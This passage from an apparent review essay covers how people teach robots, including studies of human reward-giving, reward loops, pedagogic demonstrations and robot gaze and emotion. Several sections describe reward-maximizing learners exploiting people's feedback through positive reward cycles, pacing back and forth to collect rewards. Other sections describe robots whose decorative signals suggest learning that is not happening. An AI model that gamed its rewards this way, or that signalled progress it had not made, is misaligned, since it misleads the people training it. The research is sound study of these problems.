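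Participants also sometimes seem to have been overconfident. When they were most confident that a robot would succeed, its stated success rate averaged only about 76%.

Information about similar tasks may have helped less because tasks that look alike to a person can differ for a robot. Sheidlower and colleagues had three lab members judge which tasks were similar by comparing the skills they required. The lab members matched moving a can of soup to the refrigerator with moving a bottle of tea to the refrigerator door. The same model succeeded with the soup in four of five attempts, but with the tea in only one of five. It sometimes grasped the soup can and then stopped, while in the tea task it tried to pick up a different object. Five attempts at each task are too few to establish a real difference, but someone who had seen the robot put away the soup would probably have expected it to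 put away the tea.

These participants did not teach the robots, and the researchers did not tell them what kind of model the robots ran on. We found no study that compares what a robot built on a large pretrained model generalizes to with what its teachers said they expected, so we have no direct evidence on whether wider generalization has narrowed the mismatch.

I suspect it has narrowed the mismatch in some respects and moved it in others. A teacher who assumes that the robot will recognize a blue cup after seeing a white one is more likely to be right than she was with a robot trained only on her recordings. But she may take the robot's ability to follow spoken requests as a sign that it shares her concepts and understands her goal. The failures with the brush and the tea show that this doesn't follow.

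The new failures may also be harder for her to predict. On the shelf, the robot fails when the cup is too far from any demonstration, so a teacher who knows how far is too far can predict where it will fail. With a pretrained model, success also depends on training data she has never seen. The robot may handle a cup unlike any she has shown it, then fail with one that looks almost the same to her.

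## Rewards and demonstrations given as messages

When the owner of the kitchen robot presses the green button, she probably means something like "yes, that's right". A child who hears "well done" after putting a mug on the upper shelf can take it as a message about what his mother wants. A reinforcement learning program instead learns to collect as many presses as possible, and the behavior that does this may not be the one the owner had in mind.

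In a task with a single choice, such as which of two shelves to use, either kind of learner will come to prefer the shelf that earned the green press. The difference matters when a task has several steps, because a program that maximizes reward may return to an earlier step and earn the same press again.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of learner people's feedback suits. Two of the experiments first appeared in a conference paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015).

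### Two learners and one set of rewards

The researchers described two model learners. The reward-maximizing learner works like the reinforcement learning programs described earlier, multiplying future rewards by a discount factor, g, for each further step.

The action-signaling learner treats each reward as evidence about the policy the teacher wants. It begins with a probability for every possible policy and raises the probability of those that would explain the feedback. In the version that people later taught, feedback ran from −1 to 1, and each signal changed the odds that an action was right by a simple rule:

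new odds = old odds × e^(2 × feedback)

A treat worth 1 multiplies the odds that a step is right by about 7.4, and praise worth 0.5 multiplies them by about 2.7. A scolding worth −0.5 divides them by about 2.7, and doing nothing leaves them unchanged. Twenty treats for the same step would make this learner very sure that the step is right but give it no reason to go back and repeat the step.

Suppose the robot arm is holding a mug one move away from the upper shelf. If it puts the mug on the shelf, the owner gives it 2 and the task ends. If it backs away, she takes off 0.5, and when it moves toward the shelf again she gives it 1. As comments on the arm's movements, these are all reasonable. But backing away and returning earns a net 0.5 before discounting, and the arm can do it again and again:

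value of looping forever = −0.5 + g − 0.5g² + g³ − … = (g − 0.5) / (1 − g²)

| Discount factor | Value of finishing now | Value of looping forever | What the reward-maximizing arm learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 0.57 | To finish |
| 0.90 | 2 | 2.1 | To loop, by a narrow margin |
| 0.95 | 2 | 4.6 | To loop |

The two options have equal value at a discount factor of just under 0.90. The program that learned to bake a cake in the simulated kitchen used 0.75, and at that setting the arm would learn to put the mug away. At 0.95 it would learn to wave the mug back and forth in front of the shelf. An action-signaling arm would put the mug away at either setting, because the owner rewarded finishing and punished backing away.

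Ho and colleagues call such a loop a positive reward cycle, a sequence of actions that brings the learner back to where it started with a net gain. A time limit doesn't necessarily prevent it, because the learner can loop until it has just enough moves left to finish. The owner can prevent it by subtracting as much reward for backing away as she gives for returning, so that no loop produces a net gain, whatever the discount factor. She could also stop rewarding the return.

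### What people rewarded

To find out whether people avoid such loops, the researchers had online workers train a virtual dog on a grid of nine tiles. The dog had to follow a path from the bottom left corner up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, which took four moves. It was supposed to avoid the other four tiles, which were garden. The researchers chose dogs because people are familiar with them but unlikely to credit them with sophisticated thinking.

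| Experiment | Learner | People | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 24 different dogs, each making one move | 39 | 36 people gave feedback that contained a profitable loop |
| 1b | The same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 80 | 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 did so |
| 2a | One dog, scripted to improve over 8 days | 37 | A six-step loop still earned 0.67 on average |
| 2b | One dog, scripted to improve and then do the task perfectly for 7 days | 41 | The same loop earned 0.19, not clearly more than zero |
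| 3a | Dogs that learned from the feedback and sometimes moved at random | 180 | People taught the whole task better to action-signaling learners |
| 3b | The same dogs without the random moves | 180 | The same |
| 3c | A virtual four-year-old who learned like the dogs in 3a | 180 | The same |

In the first experiment, participants responded to each of the 24 possible moves a dog could make on the grid. They chose from a scale that ran from a mild shock through scolding, nothing and praise to a few treats. The researchers combined each person's responses into a complete set of rewards and looked for loops that a dog could exploit. For loops through the garden, which usually included punishments, they relied on participants' judgments of whether a dog would like the whole sequence better than nothing.

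One loop, up the path and back down through the garden, earned 1.20 on average, more than the treats for any single move. People punished about as much as they rewarded, with an average response of −0.03 over all moves, so these loops did not depend on the surplus of positive rewards that people gave the simulated kitchen helper.

The responses fell mainly into two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, as the action-signaling model predicted. Another 16 rewarded almost any move onto the path, even one that took the dog away from the house. Neither model predicted this second pattern, which Ho and colleagues call state training. A dog could exploit it by walking up and down the path. Most of these 16 mentioned the house when they described the task, so they apparently understood it. They may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" first, or assumed the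 dog already thought of the tiles as two kinds of ground. In the 2015 analysis of the same data, only one person's feedback was consistent with training a reward-maximizing dog.

A shock or a biscuit seems less like a message than "good dog" does and more like an incentive, so Experiment 1b compared the two kinds of feedback. One group had a scale of shocks, taps, rubs and biscuits, and the other had a scale of scoldings and praise. The two groups responded in much the same way, so people used physical rewards and punishments as they used words.

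People might still have planned to withdraw the rewards once a dog had learned the task. In the second pair of experiments, the dog improved regardless of their feedback, and people reduced their rewards only slowly. Near the end of experiment 2b, after the dog had gone seven days without a mistake, people still gave an average reward of about 0.43 for correct moves along the path. By then the researchers could no longer show that the one loop they tested gave the dog a net positive reward.

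### When the learner exploited the rewards

In experiments 3a to 3c, the learners responded to the feedback. Each person taught one of six learners for ten game days of up to ten moves each. Two of the learners were action-signaling. The other four maximized reward, two by Q-learning and two by planning with a complete map of the grid.

All six programs learned to stay on the path. But the reward-maximizing ones often moved back and forth along it, collecting rewards, and people rarely got them to go into the house reliably. Programs that were better at maximizing reward tended to learn the task worse. Q-learning programs that started with low value estimates for untried moves did relatively well in the first of these experiments because they often stuck to moves that had already earned rewards and never found the back-and-forth loops.

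Teachers could see the dog exploiting some of their rewards, and someone who thought of rewards as incentives should have cut those. But teachers cut rewards no more for the reward-maximizing learners than for the others. In experiment 3a, they gave slightly more reward to the planning programs, which were the best at exploiting it. In experiment 3b, they gave the reward-maximizing learners more reward for correct moves near the house.

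The researchers also tried two simulated teachers. The first rewarded every correct move, and it taught the action-signaling learners well but mostly failed with the others. The second gave a large reward for entering the house from the path and punished moves into the garden or back along the path, and it taught all six programs. So the reward-maximizing learners had enough time to learn the task, and their poor results came from the feedback they received.

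Experiment 3c replaced the dog with Alex, a boy who tracked mud into the house and had to learn to reach the bathroom without walking on the white carpet. People again failed to adjust their rewards when the learner exploited those rewards. This is evidence that people use rewards in much the same way for a pretend child and a pretend dog, which supports the claim that people have one general way of teaching with feedback.

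None of the people in these experiments thought they were teaching a robot. Hilpert and colleagues cite the experiments as a sign of a persistent misalignment between users' assumptions and how reinforcement learning works. Extending the findings in this way is plausible, but the lessons with the pictured computer showed that people do not treat every machine as they treat a living learner.

### Whether people meant the rewards as messages

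The loops are strong evidence that people did not design their feedback for a far-sighted learner that maximizes reward. They are weaker evidence that people expected the learner to interpret the rewards as messages, because at least two other explanations fit.

One possible explanation is that people pictured a shortsighted dog. A learner that cares only about the next treat would not enter a loop that begins with a scolding, so a teacher who expects such a learner can safely reward every correct step. Ho and colleagues partly addressed this by asking participants what dogs prefer. Of the 39 people in the first experiment, 32 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by three praises than nothing. They evidently believed that dogs weigh later rewards against earlier punishments. But someone can believe that a dog would prefer that sequence without expecting it to plan how to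 get it.

The other explanation is that loops are hard to notice. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create them by mistake. These people know that the program maximizes reward, so a loop does not by itself show that the teacher expects something else. The live lessons are some evidence against this explanation, because people persisted after they had seen the dog pace up and down. But a pacing dog can also look forgetful or easily distracted, and a teacher who saw it that way might naturally reward it each time it turned back toward the house. The feedback alone is not enough to tell how people explained the pacing.

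Evidence also comes from people who receive rewards and punishments. Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) note in *Social is special* that psychologists have often assumed that rewards from other people work through the same learning mechanisms as rewards from the environment. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021), people expected a harmless punishment that conveyed a message to work as well as a harmful one. If punishment worked only through harm, the harmless one should have had little effect.

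The 2019 paper reviews earlier research which found that learners sometimes took praise badly and criticism well when they believed the teacher already knew their ability. A learner might reason that a teacher who praises him for something easy thinks he is not very capable. Treating praise as a fixed amount of reward can't explain this reversal.

Children and dogs may also treat rewards as messages, but this is less certain. Ho and colleagues point out that people manage to teach both, even though both are good at maximizing rewards. They suspect this is because children and dogs recognize the teacher's intention, and mention in support that dogs, unlike wolves, respond to signals such as eye contact. They leave open whether parents create loops that real children exploit. For example, a child who gets a sweet each time he stops hitting his sister might hit her again to get another.

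### Judging an action by what the learner usually does

A learner that treats a reward as a message still has to work out what it means. "Good" might mean that an action was right, or only that it was better than usual. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on how the learner has been behaving. They call such feedback policy-dependent.

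Online workers trained a virtual dog three times to walk to a yellow tile by the shortest route that avoided the green tiles. The first two times, the dog walked straight through the green tiles, took an unnecessary detour around them, or followed the best route. The third time, it always took the detour. The researchers compared how the workers rated the dog's first step on the third walk, on a scale from −50 to 50.

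| What the dog had done before | Mean rating of the same step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the green tiles | +9.8 | +24 |
| Taken the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Followed the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues compare this with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage:

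advantage of an action = value of that action − average value of what the learner currently does

Suppose a mug left on the counter is worth 0 to the owner, a mug on the lower shelf 0.5 and a mug on the upper shelf 1. If the arm has been leaving mugs on the counter, putting one on the lower shelf has an advantage of 0.5, so she praises it. Once the arm reliably uses the upper shelf, the same action has an advantage of −0.5, so she objects. Using the upper shelf has an advantage close to 1 at first, but this falls to 0 as it becomes routine, which fits an owner who praises the arm warmly for its first success and says nothing after the twentieth.

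The advantage does not explain all the ratings. A dog that takes the same detour as before is doing what it usually does, so the step has an advantage of 0, yet participants gave this step the lowest average rating. They may have been comparing the dog with the best route, or may have lost patience with a dog that repeated its mistake. The ratings for the second and third groups did not clearly differ. People seem to judge both whether the dog is making progress and whether the action is good enough, much as the people who watched the cleaning robot did.

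Withdrawing praise can undo what a reward-maximizing program has learned. Suppose the arm's stored value for releasing a mug on the upper shelf is 1, the task ends there, and the learning rate is 0.3. If the owner stops responding and the program counts her silence as a reward of 0, the value falls to 0.7 after one success, 0.49 after two and 0.34 after three. She stopped because the arm had learned the task, but the program lowers its estimate as if the action had become less useful.

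MacGlashan and colleagues designed a program called COACH to avoid this. It treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, and makes the action it has just taken more or less likely in proportion to that feedback. Silence therefore leaves the policy unchanged. They used COACH to train a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, to perform five behaviors. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, but people usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean, so the program applies feedback to slightly earlier actions.

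COACH doesn't settle how a learner should interpret praise. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can behave suboptimally under three kinds of feedback, including feedback based on the advantage, and they proposed a variant that they proved converges for all three. The action-signaling learner has a different problem with policy-dependent feedback. If its teacher praises a detour because it improves on the learner's earlier behavior, the learner takes the praise as evidence that the detour is right and will need later criticism to change its estimate.

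### Demonstrations chosen to inform

People can also choose a demonstration for what the learner can infer from it. If the owner only wants a clean counter, she puts away the nearest cup, but if she wants the robot to understand her rule, she may pick a cup that makes the rule clearer.

In *Showing Versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) modeled this difference and found in two experiments that teachers changed their demonstrations in the ways the model predicted. These changes also helped standard inverse reinforcement learning programs, which, like the tidying robot, infer a person's goal from her behavior. Informative demonstrations can therefore help even a learner that does not recognize them as teaching.

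In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when a robot misjudges whether its teacher is literal or pedagogic. A literal teacher just pursues her goal, and a literal robot assumes that she does. A pedagogic teacher chooses demonstrations to inform a literal robot, and a pedagogic robot assumes that she has done so.

Suppose the owner's rule is either "mugs and glasses go on the upper shelf" or "only mugs do". The broader rule is true 80% of the time, and the robot starts out 80% sure of it. The owner demonstrates her rule by putting away one item. If the narrower rule is true, she has to use a mug. If the broader one is true, a literal teacher is equally likely to pick a mug or a glass, while a pedagogic teacher picks a glass because it rules out "only mugs".

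Now the robot sees her put away a mug. This is twice as likely under the narrower rule if she is literal, so a literal robot's odds in favor of the broader rule fall from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1. It still guesses the broader rule. A pedagogic robot concludes that the narrower rule must be true, because otherwise she would have chosen a glass. The pairings do very differently:

| Teacher | Robot | How often the robot guesses the right rule |
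|---|---|---|
| Literal | Literal | 80% |
| Pedagogic | Literal | 80% |
| Pedagogic | Pedagogic | 100% |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 60% |

In this example, a literal robot becomes more certain after seeing a pedagogic teacher's glass but does not guess right more often. If it had initially considered both rules equally likely, and they were equally common, a pedagogic teacher would have raised its success rate from 75% to 100%.

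A pedagogic robot does worst with a literal teacher, such as the owner who has just picked up the nearest mug. Milli and Dragan prove that this pairing always does worse than the opposite mistake, a literal robot with a pedagogic teacher. A literal robot interprets a literal teacher as well as possible, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with her, and a teacher who adapts her demonstrations to a literal robot can't do worse with it than one who doesn't. A designer who is unsure about the teacher therefore has a reason to build a literal robot.

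Real teachers may fit neither description. Milli and Dragan also tested the two assumptions on data from human teaching, and they distinguish the pedagogic model from how people actually behave. For example, people deliberately taught Simon what a house was, but many of the examples they chose were not the most informative. A robot that assumed they had chosen every example perfectly would have drawn conclusions they didn't intend.

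### Robots that look for the intention

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) gives a reason to build a robot that assumes it is being taught, despite the risk. In the task it studies, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks, and only the person knows which of two shapes they are building. The first shape requires the next block to go beside the others. For the second, the person could equally well put it beside them or on top.

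A literal robot that sees her place the block at the side can become only so confident that she wants the first shape. If b is its starting probability for that shape, its confidence after her move is at most:

highest possible confidence = 2b / (1 + b)

When b is below one third, this is less than one half. The robot then completes the second shape, and nothing the person does with her next block can stop it, so Lazarski and Fisac call the robot incorrigible in the short term. The same limit applies to the literal robot in the kitchen, which can raise its 20% for "only mugs" to no more than 33% after one demonstration. The owner can show it two more mugs, after which it will favor the right rule. In the block task, the robot may finish the wrong shape before the person can correct it with more blocks.

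Lazarski and Fisac instead propose a robot that works out how a literal robot would react to each possible move, and assumes that the person chose her move with that reaction in mind. This robot can tell which of the two shapes she wants after she places a single block. She would have put the block on top if she wanted the second shape, so if she puts it elsewhere, the robot infers that she wants the first. Lazarski and Fisac prove that this approach works best for a class of tasks in which one action can reveal the goal, and they test it in the block-building task.

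They also argue that even when such a robot is wrong about its user, it responds more to what she does, which gives her more control over the outcome. The kitchen example suggests that this is only partly reassuring. The pedagogic robot responds to the choice of a mug whether or not the owner meant anything by it, which is why it scores 100% with one owner and 60% with another. The extra control is most useful to a user who knows that the robot will treat her choices as hints.

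### An error only for a literal learner

Someone could fairly object that people who give rewards as messages aren't making a mistake. The owner's rewards make sense as comments on what the arm is doing, and an action-signaling arm, which interprets them that way, would learn from them. Ho and colleagues' participants taught such learners quite successfully without training. On this view, the mismatch is between the teacher's mental model and the program, so engineers can remove it by changing the program.

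This is a good objection to calling the feedback irrational, but it doesn't show that every learner looking for messages will understand them. The 16 people who rewarded nearly every step on the path were probably telling the dog which tiles were allowed. A learner that took each reward to mean "this is the right move" would have misunderstood them. Praise for an improvement can mislead such a learner in the same way.

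A message-reading learner also depends on its assumptions about what teachers are likely to want. One of the two action-signaling programs treated all 2,592 possible policies for the grid as equally likely. The other allowed only policies that would make sense if each tile were good, bad or neutral in itself. In the first two live experiments, people taught the second program less successfully, even though its assumption seems a reasonable guess about how people think. It tended to assume at first that path tiles were valuable in themselves, when they were only a way to reach the house.

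In simulations on a nine-tile grid, the teacher who rewarded only the finished task and punished steps in the wrong direction succeeded with every learner, while the one who rewarded each correct step succeeded mainly with learners that treated rewards as signals. On that grid, the first style is safer for an owner who does not know which program her robot runs. It may be less practical for a long household task, because the robot may have to try a great many movements before it earns its first reward, and few owners would wait that long without praising it.

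## Reading attention, effort and emotion into a robot's behavior

Parents who show a child how to do something watch the child's face to see whether he is following. If he looks away, they may wait or wave the object, and if he looks puzzled, they may show him again. Pitsch, Vollmer and colleagues describe this in *Tutoring in adult-child-interaction*, where parents taught infants of 8 to 11 months to nest cups. The parents moved the cups in high arches, which guided the infants' gaze, and parent and infant kept adjusting to each other. Their earlier analysis, *On the loop of action modification and the recipient's gaze* (2009), stresses that the learner's reactions during a demonstration affect how the parent carries it out.

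Watching an infant's gaze makes sense because an infant who isn't looking at a cup can't see where it goes. In a robot, the head, the sensors and the learning program are separate parts, and designers decide whether to connect them. A kitchen robot could record a cup's path with a ceiling camera while its head faces the window, or turn its head to follow the cup without storing any data.

### A robot that watched without learning

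Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues (2014), in *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them*, tested how a robot's gaze affects its teachers. They asked 59 adults with almost no experience of robots to teach eight everyday actions to a full-size humanoid robot across a table, and excluded one who ignored the instructions. Only the object's final position mattered in some actions, such as hanging up a phone, while the movement itself mattered in others, such as wiping a window with a sponge. The researchers told participants that the robot would try to copy them, and participants could repeat each demonstration as often as they liked.

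Each participant met the robot with one of three kinds of gaze:

- With social gaze, the robot followed the object, or followed it for two seconds and then looked ahead to where it would end up. It also looked at the teacher's face before and after its own attempt.
- With random gaze, it switched between the object, the object's start and end positions, and the teacher's face and resting hand. The researchers based the timing on recordings of children aged 12 to 24 months, but the robot's gaze did not respond to the teacher's movements.
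- With static gaze, it stared at a point between the teacher's face and the object's starting position.

The robot's gaze could not reflect learning, because the robot did not learn. A magnetic tracking system supplied the object's position, so the robot recorded a movement just as well while staring at a fixed point. Afterwards it either reproduced the movement or carried the object straight to its final position. The researchers had chosen the response to each action in advance, and further demonstrations never changed it.

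The table gives averages for people's first demonstrations of the actions.

| Measure | Social gaze | Random gaze | Static gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the demonstration | 9.0 s | 8.9 s | 6.7 s |
| Speed of the object | 0.24 m/s | 0.28 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| Acceleration | 1.27 m/s² | 1.51 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |
| Share of time spent pausing | 17% | 18% | 16% |

People took a third longer with social gaze than with static gaze and moved the object a quarter more slowly. The type of gaze made no clear difference to pauses, how rounded the movements were or how much space they covered.

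This helps explain why people in earlier experiments moved fastest for a pictured computer and slowest for a simulated robot that responded. Here the robot and the tasks were the same for everyone, and people still moved faster when its gaze stayed still. But the differences between social and random gaze were not statistically significant. Compared with static gaze, random gaze clearly reduced only acceleration, and its effect on demonstration length fell just short of significance. Vollmer and colleagues suggest that even random gaze seems to open a channel of communication. Teachers may therefore adapt their movements to a robot that looks lively, whether or not it is following them. With only about 20 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between social and random gaze.

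The experiment also had no human learner for comparison. People may have slowed down for the robot that seemed attentive, hurried with the one that stared, or both.

### Repeating a lesson the robot could not use

People demonstrated an action 1.6 times on average when the robot copied the whole movement, and 2.6 times when it went straight to the end. When it went straight to the end of actions such as wiping a window, the average was 3.0. These teachers were right that the robot had failed to copy what mattered, but another demonstration could not help, because the researchers had set the robot to ignore the path for that action.

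People also repeated their demonstrations when the robot took the direct route in tasks where only the final position mattered, although Vollmer and colleagues had intended that route to be the correct response. The reported averages imply about 2.3 demonstrations, compared with 1.6 when the robot copied their path, but the paper gives conflicting statements about whether this difference was significant. The teachers generally treated a fuller copy of their movement as more correct, perhaps because they cared about details that the researchers considered incidental.

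The robot took a direct route because its program used only the last point of the recording, whereas a child who took one might have understood the goal and found a simpler way to reach it.

### Adjusting from moment to moment

Averages over whole demonstrations can hide how teachers respond to a robot's gaze. Suppose two teachers each pause for one second while moving a toy frog. One pauses when the robot looks away and continues when it looks back, while the other pauses to get a better grip. Total pause time can't distinguish the teacher who is responding to the robot from the one who isn't.

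Pitsch, Vollmer and Muehlig (2013), in *Robot feedback shapes the tutor's presentation*, looked for such responses while people showed a humanoid robot how to make a frog jump across a table. They found that teachers adjusted their pauses and the speed and height of the movement, all features of motionese, to the robot's gaze. This is compatible with the similar average pauses in the larger experiment, because a teacher can pause at different points without pausing more overall. Close analysis of this kind is good for showing how a pause fits into an exchange, but less suited to estimating the size of the effect across many teachers.

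A robot's response is contingent when it depends on what the teacher does. Fischer, Lohan and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of the contingency of robot feedback on HRI*, had people teach shapes and a stacking task to iCub, a humanoid robot. In one condition, the robot responded without words to where the teacher looked and how she demonstrated. In the other, it reacted to whatever stood out in the scene. Contingency affected the complexity of people's verbal instructions and how much they structured the task for the robot in advance.

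Fischer, Lohan and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of different kinds of robot feedback*, also examined whether teachers respond to visible progress. Their robot advanced from a stage before language to producing keywords, whether it responded to the teacher's social behavior or only tracked the objects she presented. Teachers adjusted to the robot when it responded to their social behavior, but their behavior did not change significantly when it only tracked objects, even though it was visibly learning.

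So teachers don't always treat a robot's improvement as a reason to teach differently. They may still have noticed the keywords but kept teaching the same way because they thought it was working well enough.

This need not conflict with the effect of random gaze, which also did not depend on the teacher, because the experiments measured different things. With random gaze, people accelerated the object less sharply in their first demonstrations than they did for a robot that stared. Fischer's group studied whether teaching changed as the robot progressed. Perhaps any lively movement makes people demonstrate more carefully at the start, but they need to see the robot respond to them before they keep adjusting. None of the experiments described here shows this directly.

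### A robot that seemed to care about its score

A robot's emotional remarks can also affect how much effort people put into teaching it. In *Robots that express emotion elicit better human teaching*, Leyzberg, Avrunin and colleagues (2011) asked people to teach a robot several dances. The robot faced the participants and appeared to copy their movements as they followed instructions on a screen behind it. After each demonstration, the robot received an accuracy score, and the participant chose whether to demonstrate the dance again.

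The researchers set the robot's dancing and scores in advance and kept them the same for everyone. Only the robot's comments on its scores varied. One group heard emotional responses that suited the scores, another heard emotional responses that often did not, and a third heard apathetic responses.

Leyzberg and colleagues measured teaching by how often and how accurately people demonstrated the dances. People whose robot responded with appropriate emotion did significantly better on both measures than the other two groups. The robot's scores did not measure the person's teaching and could not improve because of it.

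The robot's emotional speech evidently had to suit the situation to motivate people, since a robot that sounded disappointed by a good score did not do as well as one that sounded pleased. But the researchers had invented the scores, so even a fitting emotional reaction need not have anything to do with learning.

The experiment does not show why people worked harder. They may have believed the robot could improve, felt sorry for it, or enjoyed teaching it more. Only the first explanation would involve a mistaken belief about how the robot learns.

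### What a nod or a silence tells the teacher

Two errors can follow when a teacher judges a robot by the signs she would look for in a child. She may take responsiveness for learning, or take silence for inattention or even refusal. Both come from assuming that the signs depend on the learner's state in the way they do in a person. Probability makes this clear:

new odds that it has learned = old odds × (chance of the sign if it has learned / chance of the sign if it has not)

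Suppose a child nods after 90% of the demonstrations he understands and 20% of those he doesn't. If his teacher starts at even odds that he has understood, a nod multiplies those odds by 4.5, so she should then be about 82% sure. If he doesn't nod, she should be only about 11% sure, because he stays still after 10% of the demonstrations he understands and 80% of those he doesn't.

Suppose a robot nods after every demonstration, whether or not it has learned. The teacher should stay 50% sure that it has learned. If she treats the nod like the child's, she will be 82% sure and may stop teaching too soon. A robot that never nods gives her no information either. But if she treats its stillness like the child's, she will be only 11% sure and may repeat a lesson the robot has already learned, or give up on the robot.

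Dallas and colleagues argue that when a robot only appears to adapt, a teacher can mistake its responsiveness for learning and put in more and more effort without changing its future behavior. If she chooses when and how to correct the robot, she may still feel that she is influencing it. Giving her more ways to provide feedback doesn't help if the robot uses none of them.

The evidence that responsive robots change how people teach is stronger than the evidence that they make people believe the robot is learning. In *The Effects of Social Gaze in Human-Robot Collaborative Assembly*, people engaged sooner with a robot that used social gaze, smiled more often, and could better explain where it was looking, but they did not think it was more competent. This suggests that people don't credit a robot with every ability that its gaze might imply. It does not rule out a mistaken belief about learning,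 because a teacher can think that a robot performs poorly but is an attentive pupil.

The opposite error is hard to observe because an impatient teacher may look much like one who thinks the lesson is going well. People gave shorter demonstrations to the staring robot and less accurate ones to the apathetic robot, but these measures don't show what they thought the stare or the apathy meant. Still, teachers would be prone to this error with a robot that updates only after the session, because they would see no progress while teaching.

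### Informative and decorative signals

A robot's signal is informative if it depends on something the teacher needs to know about the robot, and decorative if the robot would give it regardless of what it had perceived or learned. Manohar and Crandall (2014) list three uses for a robot's emotional expressions: communicating its internal state, encouraging people to behave in desired ways, and helping them connect with it emotionally. A decorative expression can serve the last two, but communicating the robot's state requires the expression to depend on that state.

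The same gesture can be informative about one thing and decorative about another:

| Signal | What it depends on | What a teacher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The head follows the mug that the program has located | The program's estimate of where the mug is | The robot has detected the mug, but may not learn from the demonstration |
| The neck tilts when an object is too near or too far | The object's distance | She should move the object |
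| The robot looks at the objects involved in its possible next actions | Which actions it is considering | Longer looking means that it is less certain what to do |
| The robot nods after every demonstration | The end of the demonstration | Nothing about learning |

Vollmer and colleagues describe earlier systems that used the tilting neck and the longer looks. The looks also delayed the next action, which gave the teacher time to point out the right object. A pause caused by slow computation might look the same to her, but her guidance would not shorten it. The turned head that showed a robot's guess about a sorting rule was also informative, but nearly half of its teachers misread it. Manohar and Crandall emphasize that an expression is useful only if the people around the robot interpret it correctly, and that no single set of expressions will suit every setting or person.

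Even the social gaze in Vollmer's experiment carried some information, because it differed depending on whether the robot was going to copy the path or go straight to the end. An observant teacher might have learned to predict the robot's next attempt from its gaze, but she could not have learned from it whether another demonstration would help.

### Whether a robot should be expressive

In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) had untrained people guide a robot through a physical task with speech and gestures. Questionnaires and video recordings both supported the hypothesis that implicit nonverbal communication from the robot improves the team's performance. Teamwork differs from teaching, but a teacher also needs to know when the robot is ready and which object it has noticed.

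A decorative signal could also improve learning by prompting better teaching, even if it doesn't report what the robot has learned. If the dancing robot had been recording demonstrations to train on later, getting more of them, and more accurate ones, would probably have helped it learn. In *Contingency scaffolds language learning*, Lohan, Rohlfing and colleagues (2013) similarly study how a robot's behavior can elicit responses from people that make its learning easier.

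Vollmer and colleagues suggest that a robot could deliberately take the direct route to test whether the path matters. People repeated the demonstration about 3.0 times when the path mattered and 2.3 times when it didn't. The robot could learn only a little from their reaction, since they often repeated the demonstration in both cases. The test also requires the robot to make what looks like a mistake, which could take up the teacher's time and lower her opinion of the robot.

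More careful teaching also does not always help the robot. Vollmer's robot reproduced a movement at the speed of the person's demonstration. A teacher who slowed from 0.32 to 0.24 m/s because the robot seemed to be watching would therefore have got a copy that took a third longer over the same path. Unlike a child, who can recognize that his mother is moving slowly for his benefit, a program that copies the timing learns to move slowly.

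The charge that expressive robots mislead people is strongest when the robot learns nothing from the lesson. Dallas and colleagues argue that such a robot's interface hides its lack of improvement. That may be justified in an experiment like Vollmer's, where participants received an explanation afterwards, but an owner at home would get none. She might also blame herself for the lack of progress, since people in the assembly experiment felt more responsible for how the task went when the robot looked at them socially.

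The charge is weaker when the robot does learn from the extra effort, even if its enthusiasm is scripted, because the owner's time is not wasted. But she still can't tell from that enthusiasm which demonstrations the robot needs or when she has given enough, so she may keep repeating the easy cases that seem to please the robot.

Designers can avoid much of the problem by limiting each signal to what the robot can truthfully report at that moment. An arm that trains overnight could turn its head to follow the mug while its camera is tracking it, and stop when the camera loses it. It could confirm that it has saved each demonstration, without praising the lesson or claiming to understand. The next morning, it could show where it would now put a mug its owner didn't use in the lesson.

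## How teachers revise their picture of the robot during a lesson

A teacher can revise her beliefs about a robot by watching it attempt a task and comparing what it does with what she expected. Thomaz and colleagues looked for such changes in a simulated kitchen, where 18 people trained a robot named Sophie to bake a cake.

### Training Sophie

Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, sent Sophie back to the start. People gave rewards by dragging the mouse up to make a box greener or down to make it redder, and they trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary. The researchers then had Sophie bake alone and paid each person between $5 and $10, depending on how far Sophie got. All but one of the 18 people succeeded. On average, they rated their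 experience with machine learning at 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7, so they were not all beginners.

The number of rewards people gave per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected people to give less feedback as they got used to the task. The average over the whole session was 0.77 rewards per action, but by the third quarter many people were close to one or above it. In interviews, people said they had given more rewards after realizing that these were helping, even though Sophie did not respond at once.

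The ratio could also have risen because most of the rewards were positive and an improving learner does more things worth praising. People may also have become quicker with the mouse. The interviews support the explanation that people had changed their minds about Sophie, but Thomaz and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal.

Many participants called Sophie a "stage" learner, one that seemed to make large improvements all at once. The program changes one stored value a little after each action. Suppose it has stored a value of 0.5 for a wrong action and 0.3 for the right one, and always takes the action with the higher value. If the wrong action earns no reward and leads nowhere useful, its value falls to 0.35 the first time Sophie takes it and to 0.245 the second time. Sophie therefore makes the same mistake twice, apparently without learning anything, and takes the right action on the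 third visit.

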